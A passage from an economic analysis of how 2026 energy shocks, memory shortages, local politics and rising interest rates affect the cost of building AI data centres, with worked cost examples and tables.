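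Companies that own buildings but not computers are, on paper, the most exposed to higher electricity prices. The buildings and power works in the worked example cost $0.68 billion a year. At $150 per MWh, electricity would make up about 60% of a landlord's costs, and the price rise that adds 10% to the cost of a full AI campus would add 36% to the landlord's. McKinsey's comparison of co-location costs across countries, which excludes computing hardware, attributes the differences to electricity prices and cooling needs. But tenants often pay for the power they use, so who bears the increase depends on the contract.

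Energy matters less when companies choose where to put a whole AI campus. Before the war, European power at $150 already made the worked example about 11% more expensive than a site in Texas at $60, which is within the range of cost increases that Epoch estimates could end projects. Developers still planned European sites, partly because some customers need computers nearby or want their data to stay in the region. The IEA found that planned projects in the European Union would, if all went ahead, amount to 2.3 times the capacity already installed. But those plans had allowed for the higher price, so a further increase could still end the weakest.

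GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre costs about the same in total in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. Energy costs more in the UAE, but differences in other costs offset this. The estimate is provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the country.

Epoch suggests that Nvidia might reduce its prices if enough customers could no longer afford to power its chips. For the European campus, equipment about 14% cheaper would offset a 10% rise in total cost. Nvidia's gross margin of 70–75% leaves room for such a cut, but it would have little reason to lower prices while other buyers would pay in full. Rising rents for AI chips could also keep the same projects viable by increasing their revenue.

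Companies could also build elsewhere. If a hyperscaler abandoned a site in Germany and built the same capacity in Ohio, its global capex would hardly change. Epoch expects the United States to absorb some of this capacity, though sites with a good grid connection are scarce. Even where expensive energy makes a particular European project unlikely to go ahead, it is therefore weak evidence that companies will cut the $635 billion total.

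### Paying more to open sooner

Some American developers are willing to pay far more for power than the grid charges to avoid opening late. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. It concludes that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner. At $83 per MWh and 80% use, $500 million would pay for more than eight years of the site's electricity.

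That helps explain the interest in on-site generation, which means building power plants at the data centre. Most of these projects would burn natural gas. The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, because each turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year and data centres need almost uninterrupted power. Turbines cost between $1,450 and $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on size, so the set would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion, or 5–10% of the price of the whole campus.

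The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. If turbines are available 85% of the time, power from an on-site plant costs about $180 to $220 per MWh over the plant's life, even with gas at about $4 per MMBtu. More reliable turbines lower the cost, but it is still higher than what large industrial customers usually pay for grid power in much of the country. In Europe, where gas costs more, the IEA's range is $190 to $300 per MWh.

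A developer in Texas who chose on-site power at $180 to $220 over grid power at $60 would add 15–20% to the cost of the worked example. Epoch thought an energy crunch that raised costs by this much might end projects, yet some developers plan to pay the increase voluntarily because they expect to open earlier. An ordinary rise in power prices brings no such benefit, but their plans suggest that a well-financed American project can survive an increase of this size if demand for its computing is strong enough.

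Many of the plans are at too early a stage to support firm conclusions. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of proposed on-site plants and found that 75% of the capacity had not even reached site preparation by February 2026. It also doubts that on-site power is always faster, since turbines take years to arrive.

On-site generation ties a data centre's costs directly to fuel prices. The IEA assumes that gas turbines turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so each megawatt-hour takes about 8.5 MMBtu of gas. The one-gigawatt campus would burn about 60 million MMBtu a year. Each $1 rise in the gas price per MMBtu would add $60 million a year, or about 1% of the total cost in the worked example. The American gas price would have to rise by roughly $9 to add 10%, but in 2026 it stayed close to its 2025 level.

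Turbines were scarce before the war began. Worldwide orders in 2025 were the highest in 25 years, and buyers in the United States ordered about 54 gigawatts, nearly as much as the leading manufacturers can make in a year. The IEA could trace only about 10% of the American orders directly to data centres. Utilities placed many of the others to meet growing demand from industry, electrification and data centres that use the grid. Waiting times have reached five years or more, and prices have jumped. This raises the capex of a company that wants its own power plant, but the closure of the strait did not cause the increase.

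### Energy and helium in chip making

Higher energy prices can also add to the cost of a data centre by making its chips more expensive to manufacture. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. Epoch AI estimates that this electricity cost about $3 billion, or less than 3% of TSMC's revenue.

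Very little of that cost ends up in the price of a finished chip. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 at a 75% gross margin, so it pays its suppliers about $10,000. If 3% of that payment covers electricity, the power used to make the chip costs about $300. Doubling the power price would add another $300, less than 1% of what the customer pays. If all the computing equipment in the worked example rose in price by the same percentage, the campus would cost about $200 million more to build, or $34 million a year.

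Chipmakers could also absorb the increase. TSMC and SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, both have operating margins above 50%. Epoch concludes that Asian power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories. TSMC spends 3% of its revenue on power, so at a 50% margin its electricity bill would have to grow almost eighteenfold before it made a loss.

A physical shortage would be more serious than a high price, because chip factories cannot run without electricity. Taiwan and South Korea might have to ration power if LNG ran short. Epoch expects both governments to put chip factories ahead of other industrial users, and thinks the American government would probably help Taiwan secure gas. These are political judgements, but the value of the chips gives all three governments a strong reason to act.

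Helium caused more alarm at first. Chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers and prevent unwanted chemical reactions, and the IEA says no substitute works as well for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before Iranian strikes damaged its plants. *AI & Data Centers* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports that spot prices rose by 40–100% almost immediately, and that South Korea had been getting 55% of its helium from the Gulf and Taiwan 69%.

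By late June, however, the Asia Group judged that people had overstated the near-term danger. Chipmakers had long-term contracts and stockpiles, recycled some of their helium, and could outbid other buyers. By one estimate that Epoch cites, the semiconductor industry uses 24% of the world's helium. Losing a third of world supply would still leave more than twice what chipmakers need, so the shortage would fall mainly on users who could not pay as much. Smaller factories in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have thinner margins and fewer reserves, would be in more trouble than the makers of leading AI chips.

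### Metals, diesel and delays

The war also raised the price of some building materials. Aluminium cost 20–30% more in June than a year earlier, partly because the conflict disrupted supplies from the Gulf. Copper producers need sulphuric acid, and much of the sulphur used to make it passes through the strait. Higher diesel prices make every delivery to a construction site more expensive. The Asia Group argues that each of these increases is manageable but that together they put a growing strain on the industry.

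Increases in construction costs would have to be very large to change the total much, because buildings and power works make up only a third of it. Suppose, for illustration, that aluminium, copper and steel account for a tenth of that third. A 30% rise in the price of all three would then add about $410 million, or 1%, to the cost of the $41 billion campus. A 10% rise in the entire cost of buildings and power works would add about $1.4 billion. Spread over 20 years, that is about $70 million a year, or a little over 1% of the annual total.

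Equipment delays are a bigger threat than higher equipment prices. The Asia Group cites an April Bloomberg report that companies expected to delay or cancel about half of the American data centres planned for 2026, because transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to arrive. South Korea is an important supplier of transformers to the United States, so problems at its factories could lengthen the wait. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs more than 5% of a data centre's value, which is several times the effect of higher metal prices. But transformers were already scarce before the war, and the Asia Group does not measure how much of the delay comes from the strait.

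### The rise in memory prices

The price of memory chips, which hold the data an AI chip is working on, rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the IEA, and stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. Most of this happened before the war, and the cause was unrelated to Iran.

AI caused the memory shortage. Leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. This fast memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other memory. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

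The memory shortage raises what companies pay, and it also limits how much they can build, even with cheaper electricity. The IEA cites analysts who think the industry can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027.

The Bernstein analysts put memory makers' share of a data centre's capex at 3–4%, or about $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. If that figure predates most of the price rise, doubling the price of memory would add the same amount again, or up to 3% of the cost of the $41 billion campus, and a tenfold increase would add $9 billion to $11 billion. The largest buyers probably paid much less than that, since they tend to buy under contract rather than on the open market.

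Even a doubling, spread over six years, would add $170 million to $200 million a year for each gigawatt, more than the forecast rise in American power prices would. EIA forecasts that wholesale electricity prices will rise by $5 per MWh in 2026, mostly because of the weather, which would cost a one-gigawatt campus about $35 million a year.

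## Who pays for dearer electricity, and how bills can limit building

How quickly higher gas prices raise a data centre's electricity costs depends on how its owner buys power. One data centre may pay nothing extra for years while its neighbour pays more within the hour. Higher fuel prices can also lead households with rising power bills to persuade politicians to restrict new sites, which would slow construction even if a data centre's own bill stayed the same.

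### Four ways to buy electricity

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long contract to buy a generator's electricity, often at a fixed price. A wind, solar or nuclear plant burns no gas, so its costs stay the same when gas prices rise. If its owner has agreed to sell power to a data centre at a fixed price, the owner gives up the extra income from higher market prices. The data centre faces those prices only when the contract ends or when it needs another one. With a fixed price, a gas plant's owner would have to absorb any increase in fuel costs, so contracts for gas power often make the buyer pay for the fuel.

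Customers of a regulated utility pay published rates, called a tariff. Besides base rates, many tariffs include a fuel charge, through which the utility recovers what it spends on fuel. When gas prices rise, the utility first pays the difference itself, then raises the fuel charge to recover it some months later from all its customers, including households.

A data centre that buys at wholesale prices, directly or through a retailer that passes them on, pays more as soon as a gas plant sets a higher price. It can limit this risk by fixing prices in advance with futures, but usually for a few years at most.

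When a data centre generates its power from gas on site, its owner pays for the fuel unless the lease passes the cost on to a tenant. If gas prices rise, the power becomes more expensive from the next gas purchase at market prices, with no cheaper source of power to offset the increase.

The table shows how a $1 per MMBtu rise in the price of gas would affect the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example, which uses 7.0 million MWh a year. It assumes that efficient gas plants supply 40% of the utility's power and set the wholesale price in half of all hours.

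| Arrangement | Who pays for the rise | When | Extra cost to the campus, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price PPA with a wind, solar or nuclear plant | Nobody, though the seller forgoes income | After the contract ends | 0 |
| Utility tariff with a fuel charge | All the utility's customers | Some months later | 20 |
| Wholesale purchase | The data centre | Within the hour | 25 |
| On-site gas generation | The owner or the tenant | At the next gas purchase | 60 |

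Even the largest of these sums is only about 1% of the campus's annual cost, and US gas prices barely changed in 2026, so the choice of contract made little difference to how the war affected American data centres. It mattered far more in Europe, where a campus buying at wholesale prices would have paid roughly €370 million more a year if gas had stayed at its mid-September price, about €15 per MMBtu above the year before. A European campus with a fixed-price PPA for all its power would have paid nothing extra.

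### Hedging with a distant wind farm

Under a "virtual" PPA, the buyer and the generator exchange money but no electricity. Suppose a company with a data centre in northern Virginia signs a virtual PPA at $40 per MWh with a wind farm in West Texas. The wind farm sells its output on the Texas market. When the Texas price is above $40, the wind farm pays the company the difference, and when it is below $40, the company pays the wind farm. The company buys the power for its data centre separately, in Virginia.

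| Situation, $ per MWh | Virginia price | Texas price | Wind farm pays company | Company's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 55 | 35 | −5 | 60 |
| Gas prices rise nationwide | 75 | 55 | 15 | 60 |
| Gas prices rise, but there is no wind | 75 | 55 | 0 | 75 |
| Power runs short in Virginia only | 75 | 35 | −5 | 80 |

The contract protects well against a national rise in gas prices while the wind is blowing. It does not protect against a local shortage, which is closer to what happened in PJM in 2026. It also does not bring electricity to Virginia, because the Texas grid has only small links to the rest of the country. The data centre still needs a local connection and local power plants. A company could match its annual electricity use with wind contracts and still have a finished building without power.

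Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed more of these contracts than anyone else. In 2025, they accounted for 16,777 of the 20,448 megawatts of renewable power that companies contracted to buy, or 82%, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026). These figures are for maximum output. If the projects average 30% of that, the four companies' 2025 contracts would supply about 44 million MWh a year, enough for six one-gigawatt campuses.

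By February 2026, the four companies had contracted about 135 gigawatts of clean capacity worldwide, more than 3.6 times as much as three years earlier. Lenoir and Wilson (2026), analysts at S&P Global, argue that the companies now value this power mainly for its stable price, its independence from foreign fuel and how quickly developers can build it. The total does not measure how much of the companies' electricity bills is fixed, because it includes virtual contracts and unbuilt plants. It also includes 17 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity, some of it from new reactor designs that Lenoir and Wilson do not expect at scale before the early to mid-2030s.

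Some recent deals should protect against local price rises better than a contract with a distant wind farm would. In January, Meta signed nuclear agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts, partly from existing plants in PJM. Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to buy a power developer, Intersect, for $4.75 billion. But good terms on new contracts have become harder to get. Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates power purchase agreements, told S&P Global that data centre demand had created a "sellers' market", and that she had seen a marked increase in fossil-fuel agreements.

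The Information reported that technology executives at CERAWeek, an energy conference held in March, called it risky to rely on natural gas alone and wanted renewables, batteries and nuclear power as well.

### On-site gas and Anthropic's filing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given the clearest public account of how an AI company can end up paying for fuel. It has mostly rented computing from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, and is now moving towards its own data centres. Its prospectus for a stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, has a section on "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints".

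Some of Anthropic's planned data centres will run on dedicated gas plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel. The contracts don't cap the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some power and data centre agreements last 20 years, with prices that rise annually, and include take-or-pay terms, which oblige Anthropic to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchase contract.

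These terms help developers borrow, because a lender to a gas plant wants a customer who will pay for decades whatever happens to fuel prices. They also move the risk to Anthropic, which leases some of its chips for only five years. If demand for its models fell in year six, Anthropic could let the chip lease end but would still have to pay under the longer contracts.

Higher gas prices would probably add little cost by comparison. *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for about $3.4 billion. The seller's adviser lists a sale at that price to an unnamed AI laboratory. Allowing for spare turbines, 1.7 gigawatts could supply a campus of 1 to 1.3 gigawatts, and each $1 rise in the gas price would add $60 million to $80 million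 a year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a $1 rise would increase its annual spending by less than 0.5%.

Anthropic's bigger worry is getting enough pipeline capacity to deliver the gas, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). A low price at Henry Hub, the national benchmark, does little to help a plant if the pipeline serving it is full. In very cold weather, homes and power stations need more gas at the same time, and local prices can rise far above the benchmark. A plant that has not reserved pipeline capacity may get no gas at all.

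Hyperscalers are also planning gas-powered sites. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt off-grid data centre in West Texas, and Microsoft is developing one of about two gigawatts with the oil company Chevron 30 miles away (Pomerantz, *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, 2026). The research firm Cleanview counted 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects in October, up from 20 gigawatts in the summer of 2025. The campaign group Better Data Center Project gives a higher count of 177 gigawatts in *How AI is powered* (2026), perhaps because it also includes dedicated plants away from the data centre.

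On-site generation could eventually make gas more expensive for American data centres, which the closure of Hormuz did not do. If developers built all 110 gigawatts, plants running at half their capacity on average would burn about 11 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 9% of the American output EIA expects in 2026. That is more than twice the growth in output EIA expects in 2027. Many of these projects will probably never open, though, since most of the proposals the IEA tracked had not reached site preparation in February.

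Breakdowns have been a more immediate problem. Gas turbines cracked at small projects in Britain and at the large Memphis campus of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. Backup turbines also caused trouble at Stargate, the site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. The power an AI data centre draws can change by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains equipment, so companies have added batteries to smooth out the swings. Some developers also have no staff who know how to maintain a power plant.

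A Vantage data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, lost its on-site gas plant during the summer and ran on diesel for nearly 24 hours. Neighbours complained about the noise and fumes. A generator gets roughly 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of diesel, so at September's average price of $6.29 a gallon, the fuel alone would cost about $450 per MWh, or about $1 million a day for a 100-megawatt site. A well-funded company could easily afford that once, but frequent failures would make on-site power much less attractive.

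### From household bills to building limits

Rising fuel prices could also restrict data centres if local households blame them for higher energy bills and press officials to refuse permits or connections. The Information made this argument in March, shortly after the war began. Consumers already blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and a cold winter had raised heating costs by more than the 11% that an association of energy assistance officials had expected.

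In 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, counted 14 states whose legislatures had been debating bans. In April, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The moratorium would have stopped approvals for sites above 20 megawatts while a state council studied their effects. By late November, the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all called for moratoriums, according to *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026).

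No state had enacted a moratorium in these cases, and a governor's call for one may not lead to one. The threat is still larger than any effect power prices had on American projects in 2026. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned capacity in seven states could be delayed past 2030 or never open, with more than half of it in Texas. The estimate comes from an industry site and was made within days of the elections. The same report found that projects already under construction face much less risk, so any moratorium would probably reduce spending in later years more than in 2026.

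Other rules aim to make data centres pay their share of grid costs. Whether a new data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends largely on how much new grid equipment it needs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 20 million MWh, so the network costs $50 per MWh. A new data centre then buys another 5 million MWh a year. If it needs new lines costing $150 million a year, the average network cost falls to $46 per MWh, because more users share the old costs. If the new lines cost $400 million a year, the average rises to $56.

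Data centres often reserve far more capacity than they use in their first years, which can leave other customers paying for idle equipment. According to the Belfer Center, Virginia's GS-5 tariff requires large users to pay 85% of their transmission capacity costs while they build up to full use. A site that has reserved 100 megawatts but draws only 20 pays for most of the network capacity built for it. Texas went further with SB6, a broad law on large electricity users, while disagreements among legislators blocked wider reform in Virginia.

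In Washington, Senator Chris Van Hollen and other Democrats proposed a bill in January to make AI companies pay for any increase in electricity prices and for any new grid infrastructure they need. New York senators followed in early February with a bill to pause new data centre permits, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Both bills came before the war, so the political backlash had already begun, though the war may have strengthened it.

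### What the companies promised to pay

The White House asked for voluntary commitments. A February draft called for companies to cover their infrastructure costs, sign long-term power contracts and accept rates that did not raise nearby household bills, according to E&E News' *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*. In early March, days after the war began, the heads of seven large AI developers went to Washington to make a pledge. According to The Blaze, the major hyperscalers agreed to build or buy new generation and to pay for power delivery upgrades instead of passing the cost to households.

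Anthropic made a more detailed promise in February. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres through higher monthly electricity charges. It would also work to bring new power plants into service, and would cover any increase in other customers' prices caused by its demand until those plants opened.

The cost of a new substation is easy to identify, but the effect of a data centre's demand on electricity prices is harder to measure. Measuring it requires an estimate of what the price would have been without the data centre, which depends on which power plants would have run and which new ones other companies would have built. Anthropic plans to work with utilities and outside experts on these estimates.

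Such promises would do little for households if fuel prices rose for some other reason. If foreign demand doubled the price of American gas, fuel charges would rise even in towns with no data centre, and companies could fairly argue that they had not caused the increase. Residents might oppose new data centres anyway, and a company that had kept its promises could lose a permit because fuel was expensive.

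### What actually raised bills

The war made petrol and diesel more expensive for American households but had little effect on their electricity bills. The January storm had a larger effect on power plants' fuel costs. Because those costs reach bills after a delay, some customers may have paid for the storm in the spring, when the war was in the news. That could have led them to wrongly link their higher bills to the war.

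Grid costs raised bills in some places independently of fuel prices or data centres. Around Lake Tahoe, electricity costs had been rising for a decade, partly because the utility NV Energy had to clear vegetation near power lines and pay more for wildfire insurance. Residents also had deliberate power cuts when the fire risk was high. Kate Gordon told the Carnegie Endowment that data centres got the blame after NV Energy decided to stop supplying the area's main electricity provider.

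PJM's market monitor attributed 9% of 2026 wholesale costs to data centres, or about $5 billion of the $56.7 billion total. That total had grown by about $18 billion in a year. Even if the whole $5 billion were new in 2026, it would explain less than a third of the increase, so data centres raised costs in PJM but probably did not cause most of the rise.

### Kedrosky's argument about the queue

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that high energy prices abroad could also slow American building by pushing computing work to the United States, where the waiting list for new power was already immense. He accepted that most data centres in the United States might see no immediate cost increase, but he saw "a potential for this whole thing to seize up". The American Bazaar reported his argument, drawing on an article in Time.

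Large data centres have to wait for power while the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load and then builds whatever is missing. In northern Virginia, the wait for the local utility, Dominion Energy, is now as long as seven years, according to Avanza Energy. Sightline Climate, which tracked 777 large data centres, expected 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to be late, and found that 26% of the projects it followed in 2025 had run late.

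Data centres' electricity demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by only 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). These rates overstate the national shortage because data centres start from a small base. They used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so growth of 19% would have added less than 1% to national demand that year. The problem is that so much of the growth falls on a few local networks. Gillett (2026) similarly argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the country has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where data centres need it.

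Kedrosky's claim that work would move to the United States is weaker. Finished data centres in Europe and Asia had good reason to keep running, so unbuilt projects were the most likely to move. Epoch AI acknowledged that if they did, the shortage of grid connections could reduce the total built worldwide. But while companies can train a model almost anywhere, some other work has to stay near its users.

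The number of projects that might move is also small compared with what the United States was already building. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If new construction were split the same way and a fifth of foreign projects moved to the United States, they would add about 7% to American demand for sites. That would lengthen a seven-year queue, but it seems unlikely to halt a growing industry.

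Hyperscalers were looking abroad for cheap, subsidised power and quick connections because of limits at home, according to powershiftchronicles, an energy newsletter. The newsletter attributed a slowdown in new American projects in late 2025 more to shortages of power and transmission than to local opposition. Developers added 25 gigawatts to their plans in the fourth quarter, half as much as in the third, even though the war had not yet raised energy prices.

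Developers can also avoid the queue by generating power from gas on site, but this costs more and brings all the problems of running a power plant. The limit Kedrosky identified on American building was real, but it came from slow grid construction and rapid growth in domestic demand. Neither the delays nor the surge in on-site projects shows that expensive foreign energy had pushed much work to the United States.

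## Inflation, interest rates and the money to build

Oil can raise the cost of an American data centre even where it doesn't affect power prices, because companies borrow part of the money to build it. Expensive fuel raises inflation, and central banks respond by raising interest rates or not cutting them. Investors then want a higher annual return, or yield, on government bonds, which also raises borrowing costs for companies because they have to pay more than the government does. In the first five months of the war, yields rose enough to add far more to the cost of a new AI campus than the 2026 increase in American power prices did. But oil caused only part of that rise in yields, and the largest companies had little trouble borrowing.

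### Petrol and the inflation rate

The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, measured by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. PCE inflation rose from 2.8% in February to an estimated 3.5% in March, according to Fox Business' *High energy prices risk keeping inflation above 2% target, concerning Fed policymakers*. It reached 4.1% in May and eased to about 3.7% in June, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026*.

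The better-known consumer price index (CPI) followed a similar path. Its 12-month rate hit a three-year high of 3.8% in April, according to The Daily Star's *Most Fed officials say rate hikes may be needed*, and was 3.7% in September. October has no official 12-month rate because a government shutdown stopped price collection in October 2025. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, estimated it at about 4%, according to *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026).

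Monthly changes show the effect of fuel more clearly. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) reports that prices rose fastest in March, by 0.87%. The later figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

| Change from previous month, % | All consumer prices | Gasoline | Electricity | All except food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
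| May | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| June | −0.4 | −9.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| July | 0.1 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| August | 0.4 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| September | 0.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| October | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Gasoline makes up only about 4% of the index, but in October it cost 37.4% more than a year earlier. If total inflation was 4%, as Trezzi estimates, gasoline added about 1.1 percentage points of it, and all other prices together rose by about 2.9%. Household electricity contributed little, since its price rose less than 3% between March and October.

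Energy directly accounted for more than half of the increase in consumer prices in September but only about an eighth in October, when housing costs contributed over 30%. By then inflation had spread to goods and services with no obvious connection to oil.

### What the Fed blamed and what it did

In June, Fed staff gave three reasons why inflation was higher than a year before: past tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from the war, and surging demand from AI data centre construction (Federal Reserve, *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026*, 2026). They did not say how much each contributed. Core inflation, which excludes energy and many foods, was also rising, and reached 3.4% in May. It still includes some of the oil shock, because airlines, hauliers and chemical makers pass on their fuel costs. Several Fed officials pointed to large price increases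 in air fares, transport and petrochemicals.

Fed officials disagreed in July about AI's effect on inflation. Several thought it had raised prices in only a few categories, while several others thought AI investment was already pushing up prices more widely by adding to total demand. By late October, the "vast majority" said high energy prices were still feeding inflation, and many also blamed the AI buildout, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026). A vast majority also worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). Cheaper oil in November therefore gave the Fed little reason to change course.

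The Fed's main tool is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed had cut this rate by 0.75 percentage points in late 2025, and when the war began, investors were expecting another cut. Financial markets reacted mildly at first. According to the Federal Reserve, the price of insurance against inflation over the next year rose by nearly half a percentage point, but the price for later years barely changed, which suggests that investors expected the oil shock to pass. At the end of April, options prices still implied only about a 30% chance of a rate increase by early 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

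The Fed held its interest rate at 3.50–3.75% through July, when three voting members wanted to raise it. Its July statement, reproduced by Compliance Alliance, attributed inflation only "in part" to supply shocks, including energy. In September, the Fed raised the rate to 3.75–4.00%, its first increase in three years. It made no change in October, though two members voted for another quarter-point rise (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

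In mid-November, traders saw a 96% chance of a quarter-point increase at the meeting on 8–9 December, and Fed governor Christopher Waller was calling for half a point. In early December the rate was only a quarter-point above its pre-war level, but about half a point above where it would have been after the cut that investors had expected before the war.

European borrowers faced similar pressure. The European Central Bank had already raised its rates by mid-June, and two-year government bond yields had risen by similar amounts in many advanced economies since the start of the war.

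### Why bond yields rose

Large companies often borrow for many years at a time, so the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) matters more to them than the overnight rate. This yield rose about 30 basis points between the start of the war and the Fed's late-April meeting, about 20 more by mid-June, and another 25 to 30 by late July, for a total of roughly 75 to 80.

They were still rising in September, when Fed chairman Kevin Warsh gave his explanation for the increase. Mortgage rates, which tend to follow long-term yields, passed 7% in the autumn.

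A bond yield consists mainly of compensation for expected inflation and a real return on top of it. If fear of oil-driven inflation had been the main reason yields rose, the inflation compensation should have risen more than the real return.

Evidence from the spring and summer suggests that yields rose for reasons other than oil prices. Between the April and June meetings, hopes of peace pushed down oil futures and short-term inflation expectations, but the ten-year yield still rose, mainly because economic data were stronger than investors had expected. In the six weeks between the June and July meetings, oil prices rose sharply, but inflation compensation barely moved, and higher real returns accounted for the whole rise in yields.

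Oil could still have contributed to higher real yields through the Fed. If investors expect the Fed to raise rates in response to expensive fuel, they will want a higher real return before it does. This probably explains some of the increase in real yields, but nobody at the Fed published an estimate of how much.

Warsh attributed the rise in yields to stronger growth, geopolitics and the demand for capital from AI investment, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). EY's economists thought he had left out government deficits, volatile inflation and doubts about the Fed's credibility. On either account, AI companies were helping to raise their own borrowing costs. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment had produced about 65% of American economic growth over three quarters, though he thought the true share was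 somewhat smaller because many of the chips and machines are imported.

### What one percentage point costs

If a company borrowed the full $41 billion cost of the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example, each additional percentage point of interest would cost $410 million in the first year, about as much as doubling the $60 power price ($420 million). The table compares several changes on the same basis.

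| Change | Extra cost in the first year, $ million |
|---|---|
| Forecast 2026 rise in US wholesale power prices, $5 per MWh | 35 |
| One quarter-point increase in the borrowing rate | 100 |
| Rise in Treasury yields from the start of the war to late July | 310–330 |
| One percentage point on the borrowing rate | 410 |
| Power price doubles from $60 to $120 per MWh | 420 |

On these figures, the rise in yields cost about nine times as much as the rise in power prices. Even if oil caused only a third of the rise in yields, that third would have cost about $105 million, three times the added cost of power. For an American campus financed in the summer of 2026, oil's indirect effect through yields was therefore probably more costly than the direct effect of higher power prices.

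Assuming that a company borrows all the money gives the highest estimate of the extra interest. A company that borrowed half would pay half as much extra interest. The extra interest would also fall each year as the company repaid the loan. If it repaid the cost of the equipment evenly over six years and the rest over 20, an extra percentage point of interest would cost an average of about $280 million a year over the first six years, and about $150 million in the sixth.

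Interest rates and power prices also affect different sites. A company that sold fixed-rate bonds in 2025 pays the same interest on them whatever yields do later, while a data centre that buys power at market prices pays more as soon as those prices rise. Higher interest rates therefore mostly threaten projects that still need money, much as expensive power threatens unbuilt sites.

The increase was also small compared with what might stop a project. The campus costs about $8.7 billion a year, including a return to investors, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates adds about 5% to the annual cost. Rates would have to rise about two points to add 10%, the lower end of the range that Epoch AI thought could end some projects. By late July, Treasury yields had risen less than half that much.

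TBPN Digest's *Oil price spike threatens AI buildout through interest rate pressure* (2026) made the same argument about interest rates on 9 March, three weeks before Otto's interview. It used an estimate by the property company JLL that the next 100 gigawatts of data centres would need $870 billion of debt. Another 50 basis points of interest on that debt would cost $4.35 billion a year. The multiplication is right, but $870 billion is only $8.7 billion per gigawatt. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $4.1 trillion, almost five times as much.

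Both figures can be reasonable because JLL's covers only debt and may also leave out most of the computing equipment. Buildings and power works cost $13.7 billion per gigawatt in the campus example, and $8.7 billion would be about 64% of that, a plausible share for a property loan. If companies also borrowed the full price of the chips and servers, 50 basis points of interest on 100 gigawatts would cost $20.5 billion a year.

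TBPN Digest added that even a quarter-point rise "registers at a scale that starts to matter". By its own figures, such a rise would cost about $2.2 billion a year, or 0.3% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. That would matter more to a developer with thin margins than to Microsoft.

### Why the largest spenders hardly noticed

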